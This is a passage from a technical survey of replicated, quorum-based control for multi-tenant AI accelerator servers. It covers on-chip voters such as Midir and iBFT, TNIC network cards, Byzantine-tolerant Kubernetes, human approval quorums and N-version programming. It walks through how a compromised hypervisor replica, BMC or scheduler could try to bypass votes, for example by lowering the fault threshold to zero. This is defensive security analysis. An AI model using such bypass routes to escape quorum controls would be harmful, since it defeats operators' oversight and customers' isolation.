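A unit with 20 capability registers needs another 750 look-up tables and 3,367 registers. These numbers would grow with the number of replicas, but not if each tile contained a more powerful core, so the relative overhead would be smaller on a larger chip.

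Chip designers must choose the largest fault threshold in advance. A voter built for *f* = 3 needs room for seven replicas, but an operator can set it to a lower threshold when the machine starts.

### A vote on customer A's accelerator memory

Suppose a future version of the example server connects its processors and accelerators through T2H2 units. Three hypervisor replicas, H0, H1 and H2, manage the server with single-buffer voters and a quorum of two. An attacker controls H0 and wants to map the memory of accelerator 1, which belongs to customer A, to customer B's virtual machine. Nobody has built such a server in the published work on Midir, so this example applies the protocol to hardware it was not tested on.

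H0 cannot write the new capability directly into B's tile, because only a voter can do that. It waits until B's virtual machine makes a legitimate request for a buffer in the memory of accelerator 5. The replicas log the request and agree that the voter's next sequence number is 300. Because 300 is divisible by 3, H0 leads the first vote and substitutes A's memory for the buffer B requested.

| Sequence number | Leader's proposal | H0 | H1 | H2 | Result |
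|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | H0: give B access to accelerator 1 | Agree | Disagree | Disagree | The voter discards the proposal |
| 301 | H1: give B the buffer on accelerator 5 | Disagree | Agree | Agree | The voter installs the capability |

Between the two votes, H1 and H2 log the error, recording H0 as the replica that diverged, and reset the voter. In the second vote, H0's objection cannot block the operation, but it suspends the voter again and forces another log entry and reset. A compromised replica can slow the system down this way until the others repair or replace it. If it stays silent when it is the leader, the others have to wait for a timeout.

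An attacker who also controls B's virtual machine could make B issue a real request for A's memory. H0's proposal would then match B's request, and the correct replicas could log the request as genuine. They would still not execute it if they enforced a rule such as ACAI's exclusive ownership.

The correct replicas also need an accurate record of who owns each accelerator. An attacker who controlled the cluster scheduler could falsely report to all three replicas that accelerator 1 now belonged to B. H1 and H2 might then approve the transfer even though they were working correctly, so the attacker could get a harmful operation approved without compromising any replica. To guard against this, an operator could require proof that A had released the accelerator, and make the replicas vote to erase its memory before giving B access.

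Midir also helps protect A's secrets from H0. H0 can do most of its work without a capability for A's prompts or weights, and it cannot gain one without winning a vote. It can still read and leak anything that A puts in a system call.

### What the prototype measured

The prototype ran on a Zynq ZC702, an FPGA development board. It had three MicroBlaze processor cores, built from the board's programmable logic and running at 50 MHz. Each core served as one tile and had its own T2H2. With three tiles, the prototype could tolerate one compromised replica.

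The team measured three system calls. "Null" does no work, so its running time is the overhead of making a call. "Grant" copies a capability from one program's collection to another's. "Prime" copies one from a program's collection into a T2H2 register, where the program can use it. For comparison, the team also ran the calls on a single kernel on another tile, without voting. That kernel took an average of 1,571 cycles for null, 1,637 for grant and 1,977 for prime.

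Voting made the calls several times slower. The size of the slowdown depended partly on where the replicas kept the collections of capabilities.

| Where the capabilities are | Single-buffer voter | *n*-buffer voter |
|---|---|---|
| A private copy in each replica | 8.9 times slower for null, 9.6 for grant | Given only as a chart |
| One shared copy, changed by vote | 6.7 times slower | 7.3 times slower |

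A voted grant takes about 15,700 cycles (0.31 milliseconds at 50 MHz), 9.6 times as many as a grant by the single kernel. The shared copy saves memory but needs extra votes, so its smaller slowdown is surprising. Gouveia and colleagues do not explain the difference or specify which calls the 6.7 and 7.3 figures refer to.

They attribute most of the slowdown to caching. A core can read data in its own cache in one cycle, but every exchange with another core or a voter costs about as much as a cache miss. A single kernel needs two such exchanges, one to receive the request and one to reply. The replicas need at least seven:

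1. The client sends the request.
2. The leader proposes it.
3. The other replicas read and check it.
4. They record their agreement.
5. They wait for the result of the vote.
6. They vote on the reply.
7. They wait for the result of that vote.

Seven exchanges instead of two would make a call 3.5 times slower. The replicas also have to read sequence numbers, and with a single-buffer voter they repeatedly check whether the leader has made its proposal. These extra accesses plausibly account for the rest of the slowdown, but the paper does not measure them separately. The duration of the first vote on each call varied much more than that of later votes because the replicas were not yet synchronized.

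The *n*-buffer voter was slower in the first phase, when every replica had to write out the full request, but faster in the critical steps because there was no leader to wait for. An operator who expects calls with many critical steps might therefore prefer it despite its larger circuits.

The team also compared Midir with MinBFT, the protocol with a trusted counter, adapted to use shared memory. MinBFT took 242,824 cycles to agree on one call, about 17 times as many as the roughly 14,000 Midir took to complete a null call. MinBFT's designers intended it for networked computers, where the time to compute authentication codes matters less. The comparison shows that a chip needs its own voting protocol, but the comparison with a single kernel is a better guide to how much performance an operator would give up.

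To test larger groups, the researchers emulated the voters in software on a 24-core Intel server. As they raised the fault threshold from 1 to 7, and so the number of replicas from 3 to 15, the time for a null call grew linearly. Part of the growth came from a lock in the emulation that real voters would not need. The paper reports no timings for a system under attack, when a compromised replica could force an error entry and a reset after every vote. It also leaves the effect on whole applications to future work.

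Each replica ran fewer than 1,000 lines of code for grant and prime. The hardware logic took just over 400 lines of VHDL, a language for describing circuits. According to the table in the 2020 preprint, that total includes both kinds of voter, although a chip needs only one. The capability registers take 46 lines and a voter takes 176 or 187, depending on the kind, so a complete T2H2 would need fewer than 240 lines of logic. The code for the circuits that connect it to the chip is much longer. Both versions of the paper give 2,411 lines for it, but the entries in the preprint's table add up to 3,411.

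T2H2's short code makes it more plausible that the unit never misbehaves, but does not prove it. The team argued that the unit is simple enough to verify but did not report a formal proof. Shoker, Esteves-Verissimo and Völp (2023), in *The Path to Fault- and Intrusion-Resilient Manycore Systems on a Chip*, warn that line counts are a poor guide to hardware reliability. Their example is a trusted counter kept in ordinary registers, where one flipped bit could be catastrophic for the protocol. Error-correcting registers would tolerate some flips but make the circuit more complex. T2H2 faces the same trade-off, because a flipped bit in a capability register could give B access to A's memory without any vote.

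### Voting in write-once memory with iBFT

In *On-chip replication*, Pinto Gouveia, Graczyk and colleagues describe a later design, iBFT, that replaces the central voter with write-once memory. Each replica has its own memory, which the other replicas can read but not change. Once a replica has marked a proposal as ready or recorded a vote, the hardware rejects any attempt to alter that record. This again prevents a compromised replica from showing different things to different readers.

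The leader copies a client's request into its write-once memory and marks it as ready. The other replicas compare it with the client's own buffer and record whether the two match. The request can go ahead once *f* + 1 replicas have confirmed it. If the write-once memories might crash, the replicas also keep copies of the request and complete another round of confirmation.

After the replicas approve an operation, such as a page-table change, it still has to be carried out. Midir's voter does this itself, whereas iBFT needs a second trusted mechanism, called trusted copy, to copy the approved data to its destination. Trusted copy acts only if *f* + 1 replicas have marked the operation as ready and the replicas have dealt with all earlier operations. It copies each approved item only once, so a compromised replica cannot replay an old page-table change.

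Write-once memory eventually fills up. Before erasing it, the replicas save a checkpoint of their state, wait until *f* + 1 checkpoints match, and then vote on the reset. A flag lets a slow replica detect that a reset has happened, so it does not resume an old request or accidentally vote for the next reset.

Pinto Gouveia and colleagues tested the design on a ZC702 board with three MicroBlaze cores at 100 MHz. On average, iBFT was about 23 times faster than a shared-memory version of MinBFT, or 83 times faster when the researchers assumed that the write-once memories could not crash. They attribute most of the advantage to avoiding authentication codes. A replica that had fallen behind took 5,927 cycles to catch up, or 1,972 if the memories could not crash.

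The design software estimated that the write-once memory and reset circuits raised power use from 1.748 to 1.760 watts. However, 96% of the estimated power went to a built-in processor that the protocol does not need, so this small increase is weak evidence of the extra power use on a different chip.

The team also emulated iBFT on an ordinary x86 processor with up to 13 replicas, enough to tolerate six compromised ones. In this emulation, iBFT was about 10 times faster than MinBFT, or 16 times faster if the memories could not crash. The emulation imitates the speed of write-once memory but does not stop software from overwriting the memory using other instructions. An operator could not safely deploy it without changing the processor's microcode, which would also add the processors and their caches to the trusted computing base.

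Midir is easier to apply when the approved operation is a single write, because the voter performs it immediately. iBFT may be easier to fit to existing page tables, because its trusted copy can write to wherever the processor expects to find them. iBFT also deals more explicitly with failed trusted hardware. If *c* write-once memories have crashed, the system can tolerate *f* − *c* compromised replicas. With three replicas, *f* is 1, so one crash leaves no protection against a compromise.

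### From manycore chips to AI accelerators

The case for using Midir on an AI server starts with the observation by Gouveia and colleagues that a tile can contain a GPU or another accelerator, though their tiles contained only small processor cores. Shoker and colleagues, two of whom helped design Midir, list GPUs among the programmable hardware that could make systems more resilient, but they did not build such a system. The iBFT prototype had no accelerator either. None of these three papers reports a version of Midir for AI accelerators.

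Midir and iBFT were also designed for machines unlike the example server. *Architectural Support for Hypervisor-Level Intrusion Tolerance in MPSoCs* (Pinto Gouveia, 2022) presents them as ways to protect chips, especially in embedded systems that control physical equipment. Such a system might have one chip and a fixed set of programs, while the example server combines several chips and its customers change.

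The rest of this comparison is inference. The simplest arrangement would treat each accelerator and its memory as one tile, with a T2H2 unit at each of its external connections. Customer A's driver could then manage the page tables inside A's accelerators without a vote. The replicas would vote only on operations that cross a tile's boundary, such as giving A an accelerator or allowing it to read a region of the server's main memory. This suits the example server because no two customers share an accelerator.

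Midir would not suit a GPU that several customers share, because it provides no protection inside a tile. An attack such as *GPUBreach* could still expose one customer's data to another on the same GPU. A chip maker would have to divide the GPU into smaller tiles, each with its own T2H2, and check traffic between its compute units and its memory.

Speed is a greater concern for the permission checks than for the votes. The kernel takes no part in submitting the GPU's ordinary commands, so the system would rarely need a vote while a model generates tokens. But T2H2 has to check every access that leaves the tile, including the data that accelerators exchange. In Midir's prototype, a program needed 99 cycles to submit an access for checking and 106 to read the result, a total of 4.1 microseconds at 50 MHz. A link carries about 3.7 megabytes in that time at 900 gigabytes per second, the NVLink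 figure that Petrie and Aarne use.

A production chip could be faster than the prototype, whose cores reached T2H2 through a shared bus. It could place T2H2 right beside the tile and check many accesses at once. Gouveia and colleagues expect this to improve speed greatly but did not measure it. Fast checking is plausible because IOMMUs already check devices' memory accesses in hardware, but nobody has shown that T2H2 can check accesses at the speed of an accelerator link.

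Operators could try to reuse the IOMMU instead of waiting for new accelerators. If a mechanism like trusted copy were the only way to write the IOMMU's tables, a compromised hypervisor replica could not redirect one of B's accelerators to A's memory. The server would still need hardware to block all other writes to those tables, including those from the processor and other devices. This arrangement also would not cover direct links such as NVLink, because their traffic does not pass through the IOMMU.

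Some privileged operations involve too much data to fit in a voter's buffer. A firmware image may be many megabytes, so the replicas would have to check it first and then vote on activating it. Shoker and colleagues suggest a similar division for reprogrammable chips, in which one kernel can prepare and load a new configuration but changes in privilege still require a vote. On an accelerator, the hardware would also have to freeze the firmware image after the replicas had checked it. Otherwise a compromised replica could replace the image before activation.

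The Midir paper leaves attacks on the on-chip network to future work, but its assumption about the network is harder to defend on a large server. If votes had to cross the switches between accelerators, an attacker who controlled a switch could drop them, or forge them unless the replicas authenticated their messages. Authentication would bring back some of the cryptography that Midir avoids, although the overhead would matter less on the slower links between chips.

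Three replicas must also fail independently, but they may not if they share a bug, a clock or a power supply. The prototype ran three cores of the same type on one board, so it tested the voting protocol but not whether the replicas fail independently.

The last difficulty is startup. In Midir, the boot software can set up the capability registers, and an operator can choose the fault threshold before the replicas start. A threshold of zero lets a single replica's proposal pass through the voter. On the example server, an attacker who controlled the BMC could presumably install boot firmware that chose this setting, which would effectively turn off voting. To prevent this, the chip would have to store a minimum threshold that firmware could not lower, or some mechanism outside the processor would have to approve the firmware before it ran.

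## Placing the vote outside the processor chip

Existing AI chips have no voters like Midir's, so an operator who wants several controllers to agree must enforce the agreement somewhere else. The operator could do this in front of the accelerators, in the network card, in the cluster manager or among a group of people.

A vote doesn't protect an operation that one host can still perform directly. Suppose three cluster managers vote against giving accelerator 5 to customer A. If the server's hypervisor can edit the IOMMU's tables on its own, an attacker who controls the hypervisor can make the assignment anyway. For each operation, the operator has to find the component that finally carries it out and make sure that component acts only with a quorum's approval.

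That component should also be simple. Shoker and colleagues warn that a reprogrammable chip would have a weak spot if its reconfiguration relied on a complex outside module, such as an ordinary processor, but they accept an outside component that is easy to verify.

### Comparing the results of several accelerators

Two of Midir's designers also worked on Samsara, which Gouveia, Sheikh and colleagues (2024), in *Resilient and Secure Programmable System-on-Chip Accelerator Offload*, designed for chips that combine ordinary processor cores with reprogrammable hardware. Programs on the cores hand heavy computations to accelerators in the reprogrammable part. Samsara gives each computation to 2*f* + 1 accelerators and compares their results with a protocol called H-Quorum:

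1. A program sends its request to a trusted component called the Controller.
2. The Controller numbers the request and writes it, with a hash, in memory that the accelerators can read but not change. It also starts a timer.
3. Each accelerator checks the number and the hash, does the computation, and writes its result in a memory of its own that no other accelerator can write to.
4. The Controller compares the results and returns one to the program once *f* + 1 of them match.

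If a minority of the accelerators produce a different result or respond late, the Controller still returns the majority's result, then reloads or replaces those accelerators. The accelerators never exchange messages, so a compromised one cannot send the others conflicting messages. H-Quorum therefore needs only two communication steps, compared with five for iBFT and four for MinBFT.

The team tested H-Quorum on an FPGA board at 100 MHz, with three small processor cores as the accelerators and a request that does no work. Using three accelerators instead of one added 1,054 cycles, or 10.54 microseconds. (The paper gives the time in milliseconds, which doesn't fit the clock speed.) H-Quorum took 32.2% fewer cycles than iBFT without hashes, and 21.6% fewer with hashes computed in hardware.

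The extra 1,054 cycles matter more for shorter jobs. One of these cores needed 128,643 cycles to compute a SHA-256 hash in software, so the delay would add less than 1%. A dedicated circuit computed the same hash in 1,593 cycles, so the delay would add about two-thirds. Large AI computations usually take much longer than either, so latency is unlikely to be the main objection to using H-Quorum for them.

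The number of accelerators is a bigger problem, because H-Quorum replicates the computation as well as the control. Midir's replicas vote on who may use an accelerator, and the customer's program then runs once. Under H-Quorum the program runs three times, so customer A would need twelve accelerators instead of four to tolerate one compromised accelerator. In return, the vote could catch a wrong answer from that accelerator, which a vote on privileged operations cannot. It would not protect secrecy, which Samsara's threat model excludes, and A's weights would be in three places instead of one.

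The results also have to match, but two correct GPUs may produce slightly different outputs because accelerators can add the same numbers in different orders and round them differently. An operator would have to force identical arithmetic or decide how much difference to tolerate, and an attacker could hide small changes within that tolerance. Gouveia and colleagues mention connected GPUs as a possible basis for Samsara but did not test any.

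Samsara's design guards well against bypass. Programs on the ordinary cores can reach the accelerators only through the Controller. Only a small dedicated processor can load new accelerator designs, and it does so only when the Controller signals. However, the Controller alone decides when to signal, so the whole system depends on it. Gouveia and colleagues intend the Controller to be a fixed circuit, and argue that its few hundred lines of hardware description would be easy to verify. In the prototype it was software on another core, so the tests provide little evidence of how well a real Controller would resist an attack.

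On the example server, the hypervisor has a direct PCIe path to the GPUs. A component like the Controller would have to sit on that path and block everything else. It could then avoid tripling the number of GPUs by comparing orders from three hypervisor replicas instead of results from three accelerators. This is an untested extrapolation.

### Signing messages in the network card

Controllers on separate machines have to vote over a network, where a compromised one can send conflicting messages. The trusted counter in the earlier example of X, Y and Z prevents this. Servers in a cloud often have different processors, whose trusted execution environments differ in how they are programmed and how secure they are. *TNIC* (Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues, 2025) puts such a counter in the network card, so it works the same way whichever processor the server has.

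When a host sends a message, a small unit in its card adds the next counter value and the card's identity, then computes an authentication code with a secret key that the host does not have. The receiving card checks the code and the counter before it passes the message to its own host. An attacker who controls the operating system and all the networking software on either host still cannot forge a message or reuse a counter value.

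TNIC keeps a separate counter for each connection, so X could still send Y and Z different messages with the same number. To broadcast safely, X has to create a single signed message and send it to both.

In the team's voting protocol, the lead replica carries out a request and sends the others a signed message containing the request and its result. The others repeat the work, compare results, and send their own signed messages to all the replicas and the client. With three replicas, the client accepts a result when two of them report it.

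The card proves who sent a message but cannot show that the message is true. Receivers catch a false result by working out what the sender should have done, which works only if correct replicas always reach the same result from the same input. Giantsidi and colleagues state that TNIC cannot convert systems that lack this property.

Creating a signature took 23 microseconds on real cards, including 16 to move data between host and card. Equivalent services in protected environments on Intel and AMD processors took at least twice as long. Sending a message took 3 to 20 times as long as on similar network hardware without the protection, where small messages took about 5 microseconds. The delay grows with message size because the card cannot compute the code in parallel.

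The team did not have enough TNIC cards to test the complete voting protocol, so it used three servers with ordinary network cards and inserted pauses to match TNIC's measured delays. In this emulation, TNIC handled four to six times as many requests as versions that relied on protected environments. An ordinary software library without tamper protection was 2.4 times faster than TNIC, and TNIC's latency was up to seven times higher than the library's. Sending messages in groups of 16 raised throughput about 15-fold.

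These delays would greatly slow the traffic between accelerators, but they matter less for a vote on a privileged operation, which needs only a few short messages. The number of connections is a bigger problem for a large cluster. The team estimates that one card can support about 32, which is enough for a few controllers to vote among themselves but too few for each controller to connect directly to every one of 1,000 servers.

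TNIC's trusted part has 2,114 lines of hardware code. Running a whole replication protocol inside protected virtual machines would mean trusting about 2.3 million lines, nearly all in the operating system. The TNIC team used Tamarin, a tool for analysing security protocols, to prove that accepted messages are genuine and arrive in order without gaps or repeats. The proof covers a model of the protocol, not the circuit.

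TNIC alone fails the bypass test for operations inside a server. A hostile hypervisor that edits its own page tables sends no message, so the card has nothing to check. The card helps only when another component performs the operation and waits for a quorum of signed messages. On the example server, that component could be a separate controller for the PCIe switches, like the one in HETEE. It would attach accelerator 5 to customer B's virtual machine only after receiving signed requests from two of three replicas. The operator would also have to close every other route to that controller, including its management port.

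### Cluster managers that tolerate lies

Most clusters already run several copies of their manager, but only to survive crashes. Kubernetes, which starts and monitors containers across many servers, stores the cluster's state in a replicated database that uses a protocol called Raft. The database copies elect a leader, which puts changes in order and sends them to the others. A change takes effect once a majority of the copies have stored it. If the leader stops responding, the others elect a new one.

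The followers don't check whether a change is correct. If an attacker controls the leader and writes "move customer A's workload to server 12", the followers store the order like any other. *P4BFT* (Sakic, Deric and colleagues, 2019) makes the same criticism of network controllers that use Raft. A five-copy database of this kind still works after two copies crash, but one bad order from the leader is enough to corrupt it.

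*On Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Multi-Master Kubernertes Clusters* (Diouf, Elbiaze and Jaafar, 2019) adds BFT-SMaRt, a protocol that tolerates Byzantine faults, to Kubernetes. The protocol runs in a container on each master, the paper's term for a server that runs a copy of the manager. The leader proposes a batch of requests, and the other masters check it and exchange hashes of what they received. With five masters, the batch can proceed once four hashes match.

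The team measured how long the masters took to agree on an empty request, both normally and while attackers flooded one master with traffic.

| Protocol and masters | Faults tolerated | No flood | Flood of 6 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raft, 5 masters | 2 crashes | 1.70 ms | 2.33 ms |
| BFT-SMaRt, 5 masters | 1 fault of any kind | 2.75 ms | 4.05 ms |
| Raft, 7 masters | 3 crashes | 2.05 ms | 2.73 ms |
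| BFT-SMaRt, 7 masters | 2 faults of any kind | 3.16 ms | 4.97 ms |

Protection against false messages therefore made agreement take about 1.5 to 1.6 times as long in normal operation. An extra millisecond hardly matters when starting a workload whose weights may take minutes to load.

In a second test, each system began with as many crashed masters as its protocol tolerates, which was two of five for Raft and one for BFT-SMaRt. The attackers then flooded one more master. Above about 4.25 gigabits per second, Raft slowed so badly that BFT-SMaRt was on average 1,000 times faster. This result is weak evidence of how either system would handle a hostile controller, because the flooded master was slow but did not send false messages, and Raft started with more masters down.

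The design also has a gap at the servers, where a local agent on each server carries out a master's commands. Diouf and colleagues describe how the masters agree, but not how the agent would check that a quorum had approved a command. A compromised master could presumably skip the vote and command the agent directly.

Even honest masters can disagree about where to place a workload. When several servers are equally suitable, Kubernetes picks one at random, so three masters deciding independently could choose three different servers. They would need a fixed rule for ties, such as choosing the lowest-numbered server.

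Research on network controllers puts the check in a better place. In a software-defined network, separate controllers tell the switches where to send traffic. *MORPH* (2019), an earlier design by three of the P4BFT researchers, describes how an attacker who modifies the logic of a network's only controller can reroute traffic or take over the network. MORPH needs two controllers for each malicious controller it tolerates, one for each crashed controller, and one more, so tolerating one of each takes four.

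In such designs, each controller decides independently and sends its decision to the switch, which changes its configuration only after receiving enough identical messages. With five controllers, two of which may be compromised, the switch waits for three matching messages. A single compromised controller cannot bypass this vote as long as the switch has no other way to accept orders.

Sending every order several times adds traffic. P4BFT reduces this traffic by letting a well-placed switch compare the messages and forward one signed copy to the switch that needs it. This cut control traffic by about 33% on average in random networks of 128 switches and by about 40% in two standard network layouts. Comparing the messages on a programmable network card took 96.4% less time than with existing software methods.

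The saving makes some switches more dangerous if compromised, because an attacker who controls a switch that compares messages for others could presumably sign false orders for all of them. P4BFT also has a central program, the Reassigner, that decides which switches compare messages and how many messages must match. An attacker who took it over could presumably lower the required number of matching messages to one. An operator would have to replicate the Reassigner too, or let it change these settings only with separate approval.

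On a cluster of AI servers, the customer's key service may be the easiest place to enforce such a vote. It would release the key for A's weights only if the server passes attestation and two of three cluster managers have signed the order to run A's model there. A single compromised manager could still start an empty virtual machine on the wrong server, but it could not get the weights into it. The hypervisor could not bypass the vote either, because it never holds the key. This would need no new accelerators, but nobody appears to have tested the combination.

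*Mutiny! How does Kubernetes fail, and what can we do about it?* (2024) points out that replicating managers does not stop failures with a common cause, such as a bad configuration or a faulty upgrade. An attacker with a stolen administrator's password can have a similar effect, because every honest manager will accept a harmful order that appears to come from someone entitled to give it. Requiring a second person to approve such orders might help in a way that adding more managers would not.

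### Human approval for rare operations

*GUILLOTINE* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes that five of seven administrators must agree to loosen an AI model's isolation and three to tighten it, but the design still trusts its hypervisor.

An operator could apply a similar rule to signing firmware. The reasoning here is arithmetic and inference, not a test result. If *k* of *n* people must approve a release, an attacker needs *k* of them to get a malicious release approved and *n* − *k* + 1 to block a legitimate one. With a quorum of three out of five, both numbers are three. Raising the quorum to four makes a malicious release harder but lets two people delay an urgent security fix.

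The signing key must be unusable without the required approvals. If one engineer keeps the key on a laptop, only office policy requires the three approvals, and anyone who steals the laptop can sign without them. The operator can store the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs only after enough people have authenticated. Alternatively, the operator can use cryptography to split the key into five shares, any three of which can produce a signature.

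The approvers also need to know what they are signing. A compromised build server could show them a harmless image and send a different one to the security module. If the build is reproducible, each approver can compare the hash of their own build with the one on the module's display.

NVIDIA, not the operator, signs the firmware for its accelerators. The operator's staff can vote on which version to install, but an attacker who controls the BMC could install another version NVIDIA has signed, perhaps an older one with a known flaw if the chip allows downgrades. To prevent this, the chip would have to require the operator's signature as well as NVIDIA's.

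Until chips do so, the operator can enforce the decision one step later, by having the key service refuse to send weights to an accelerator whose attestation report shows firmware that the approvers have not accepted. An attacker could still install the wrong firmware and put the accelerator out of service, but would not receive the weights. This protection depends on the accelerator reporting its firmware accurately, which a flaw in its first startup code could prevent.

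### Matching operations to voting levels

How often an operation happens rules out some levels for the vote, since managers on a network need milliseconds to agree and people may need hours. Urgency also matters, because a rare operation may still have to happen within seconds. An operation counts as reversible only if its harm can be undone, and restoring the setting may not do that. An operator can quickly take accelerator 5 back from the wrong customer, but cannot recover data that the customer has already copied.

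The frequencies below are rough estimates for a cluster of servers like the example, and the levels are proposals.

| Operation | Frequency | Urgency | Can the operator undo the harm? | Voting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submit GPU commands or choose a worker for a prompt | Constantly | Microseconds to milliseconds | Usually, by repeating the request | None; limit what each program can reach |
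| Change page tables inside one customer's accelerators | Often | Microseconds | Damage stays with that customer | None |
| Change the hypervisor's page tables or the IOMMU's tables | Often, in bursts | Microseconds to milliseconds | No, if data leaks | On the chip, as in Midir |
| Assign an accelerator to a customer | A few times a day | Seconds | No, if data remains on it | Several controllers, enforced at the PCIe switch |
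| Start or move a workload | Many times a day | Seconds | No, if the weights reach the wrong server | Cluster managers, enforced by the key service |
| Change which servers can exchange data | Daily | Seconds, after a failure | No, if traffic leaks | Network controllers, enforced at the switches |
| Reset an accelerator | Daily | Seconds to minutes | Mostly, by restarting the work | Cluster managers, enforced at the reset controller |
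| Install firmware | Monthly | Hours, or less for a serious flaw | Often not | People, then cluster managers for each batch of servers |
| Change a quorum, a signing key or the list of replicas | A few times a year | Hours to days | Often not | People |
| Cut a suspect server off from the network | Rarely | Seconds | Yes, apart from lost service | One controller for a few minutes, then a quorum |

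There is no satisfactory place outside the chip to vote on changes to the hypervisor's page tables and the IOMMU's tables. The hypervisor writes these tables itself, so a vote elsewhere would not stop it from making a malicious change, and waiting for a network vote on every change would slow the server down. Without Midir-style hardware, the operator has to rely on confidential computing's encryption and ownership checks to limit what a malicious change can expose.

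Firmware needs two levels of approval because people can judge whether a version should run, but shouldn't have to approve its installation on each of a thousand servers. They can approve the version's hash once. The cluster managers then vote on when each batch of servers receives it, and each server's update controller has to check both approvals before it installs anything. If the BMC can write to the firmware's storage without that check, it can install firmware that has neither approval.

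The emergency cut-off lets one controller act alone, because waiting for a quorum could give an attacker time to copy data. A compromised controller could abuse this to disconnect healthy servers. The operator can limit the damage by letting each controller cut off only a few servers at a time and having the switches reconnect them after several minutes unless a quorum has voted to keep them disconnected.

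## Keeping the replicas from failing together

A quorum limits an attacker only if taking over one replica doesn't also give the attacker control of the others. Replicas that share a bug, a password or a power supply can all fail at once from that single cause, which is called a common-mode failure.

### How much a shared flaw matters

Suppose an attacker has a 0.05 chance of taking over each of three replicas in a given period, and success with one does not affect the chance with another. With a quorum of two, the attacker needs two replicas either to force an operation through or to block one. The probability of getting at least two is:

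3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

This is about one-seventh of the risk with a single controller. Now add a 0.01 chance that the attacker finds a flaw that all three replicas share:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00725 ≈ 0.017

The shared flaw is much less likely than the compromise of any one replica, yet it more than doubles the group's risk. Adding replicas helps only a little, because the group's total risk can't fall below 0.01 however many there are.

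Replication also makes secrets easier to steal. If every replica can read the same secret, the attacker needs to compromise only one of them. With three replicas, each with an independent 0.05 chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.95³, or about 0.14.

| What the attacker achieves | One controller | Three replicas, quorum of two | Five replicas, quorum of three |
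|---|---|---|---|
| Forces or blocks an operation, no shared flaw | 0.05 | 0.00725 | 0.0012 |
| Forces or blocks an operation, 0.01 chance of a shared flaw | 0.06 | 0.017 | 0.011 |
| Reads a secret that every replica holds, no shared flaw | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

These probabilities are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for hypervisors or other low-level controllers.

### Limiting what one replica can leak

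Chun, Maniatis and Shenker, in *Diverse Replication for Single-Machine Byzantine-Fault Tolerance*, acknowledge this weakness in their own design and suggest privacy firewalls and threshold signatures as remedies.

A privacy firewall places filters between the replicas and the outside world. The filters pass on a reply only if enough replicas support it, and Midir's voted replies work on the same principle. A compromised replica, such as H0 on the example server, can still leak some data through the timing of its votes. It can leak far more through any network connection that bypasses the filters, so the operator has to close every such connection.

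Threshold signatures split a signing key among the replicas, just as an operator can split a firmware key among several people. If signing requires any two of the three shares, the chance of theft falls from 0.14 to 0.00725, or to 0.017 with the shared flaw. Requiring all three shares would cut the chance to 0.000125 if the replicas fail independently, but any one compromised replica could then block every signature.

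Splitting works for secrets that replicas use in a fixed calculation, such as signing or decrypting. It is much harder to apply to information that a replica needs to make a decision. For example, H1 cannot determine whether accelerator 5 is free without reading the record of who owns it. The best protection for prompts and weights is to keep them away from the replicas, as confidential computing does.

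### Programs written separately

One way to avoid a shared bug is N-version programming, in which several teams each write a replica from the same specification and the system takes a majority vote on the results. Its early advocates expected that separately written programs would rarely fail on the same input.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this expectation with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, different for each student, before the researchers ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a carefully checked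 reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Separating the students by institution didn't prevent shared faults. The common faults that the researchers first analysed all involved programs from both universities. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0. Knight and Leveson attributed such faults to difficult parts of the problem, not to errors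 in the specification.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the experiment used a casual development process and too little testing. They pointed to their own experiment with six programs, in which the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't measure independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also cited a NASA-led experiment, in which one of the critics had taken part, that used 20 programs and a more disciplined process and reached the same conclusion as theirs.

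Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument, but they rejected independence only for one small problem and did not say that voting was useless. Their reply gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three, an improvement of about 18 times. The failure counts in the original paper imply a far lower rate for groups of three, roughly 0.000001, if the programs had failed independently.

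In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the acceptance test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with an expected 115. Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed.

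Using different programming languages seems to have made little difference. Shape of Code counts 426 inputs on which at least two Pascal programs failed together, and 424 each for Python and Rust. If these counts come from the same data as the overall total of 429, then on at least 416 inputs, two or more programs failed in each of the three languages. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

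The same could happen to hypervisor replicas. Suppose the specification says that an accelerator becomes free when its customer releases it, but doesn't say whether someone must erase its memory first. Three teams could each implement that rule correctly without erasing the memory, and all three replicas would then vote to give customer B an accelerator that still held customer A's model weights.

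These experiments understate the security risk for two reasons. First, they used random inputs, whereas an attacker looks for inputs that defeat several programs and then uses them every time, so an overlap of 429 in a million, though tiny for accidental failures, is more than enough for an attack. Second, faulty programs with many possible outputs may disagree with one another and leave the voter without a majority, which at least prevents a wrong result. But if replicas vote only "agree" or "disagree", any two that wrongly vote "agree" form a majority.

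### Making copies differ automatically

Writing every controller three times takes a lot of work. Chun and colleagues instead propose starting from one program and randomizing the details that attackers rely on. Each replica runs in its own virtual machine on the same server, with its own variant of the operating system. The variants can differ in where they place data in memory, how they number system calls, how they encode instructions or the order in which they handle events.

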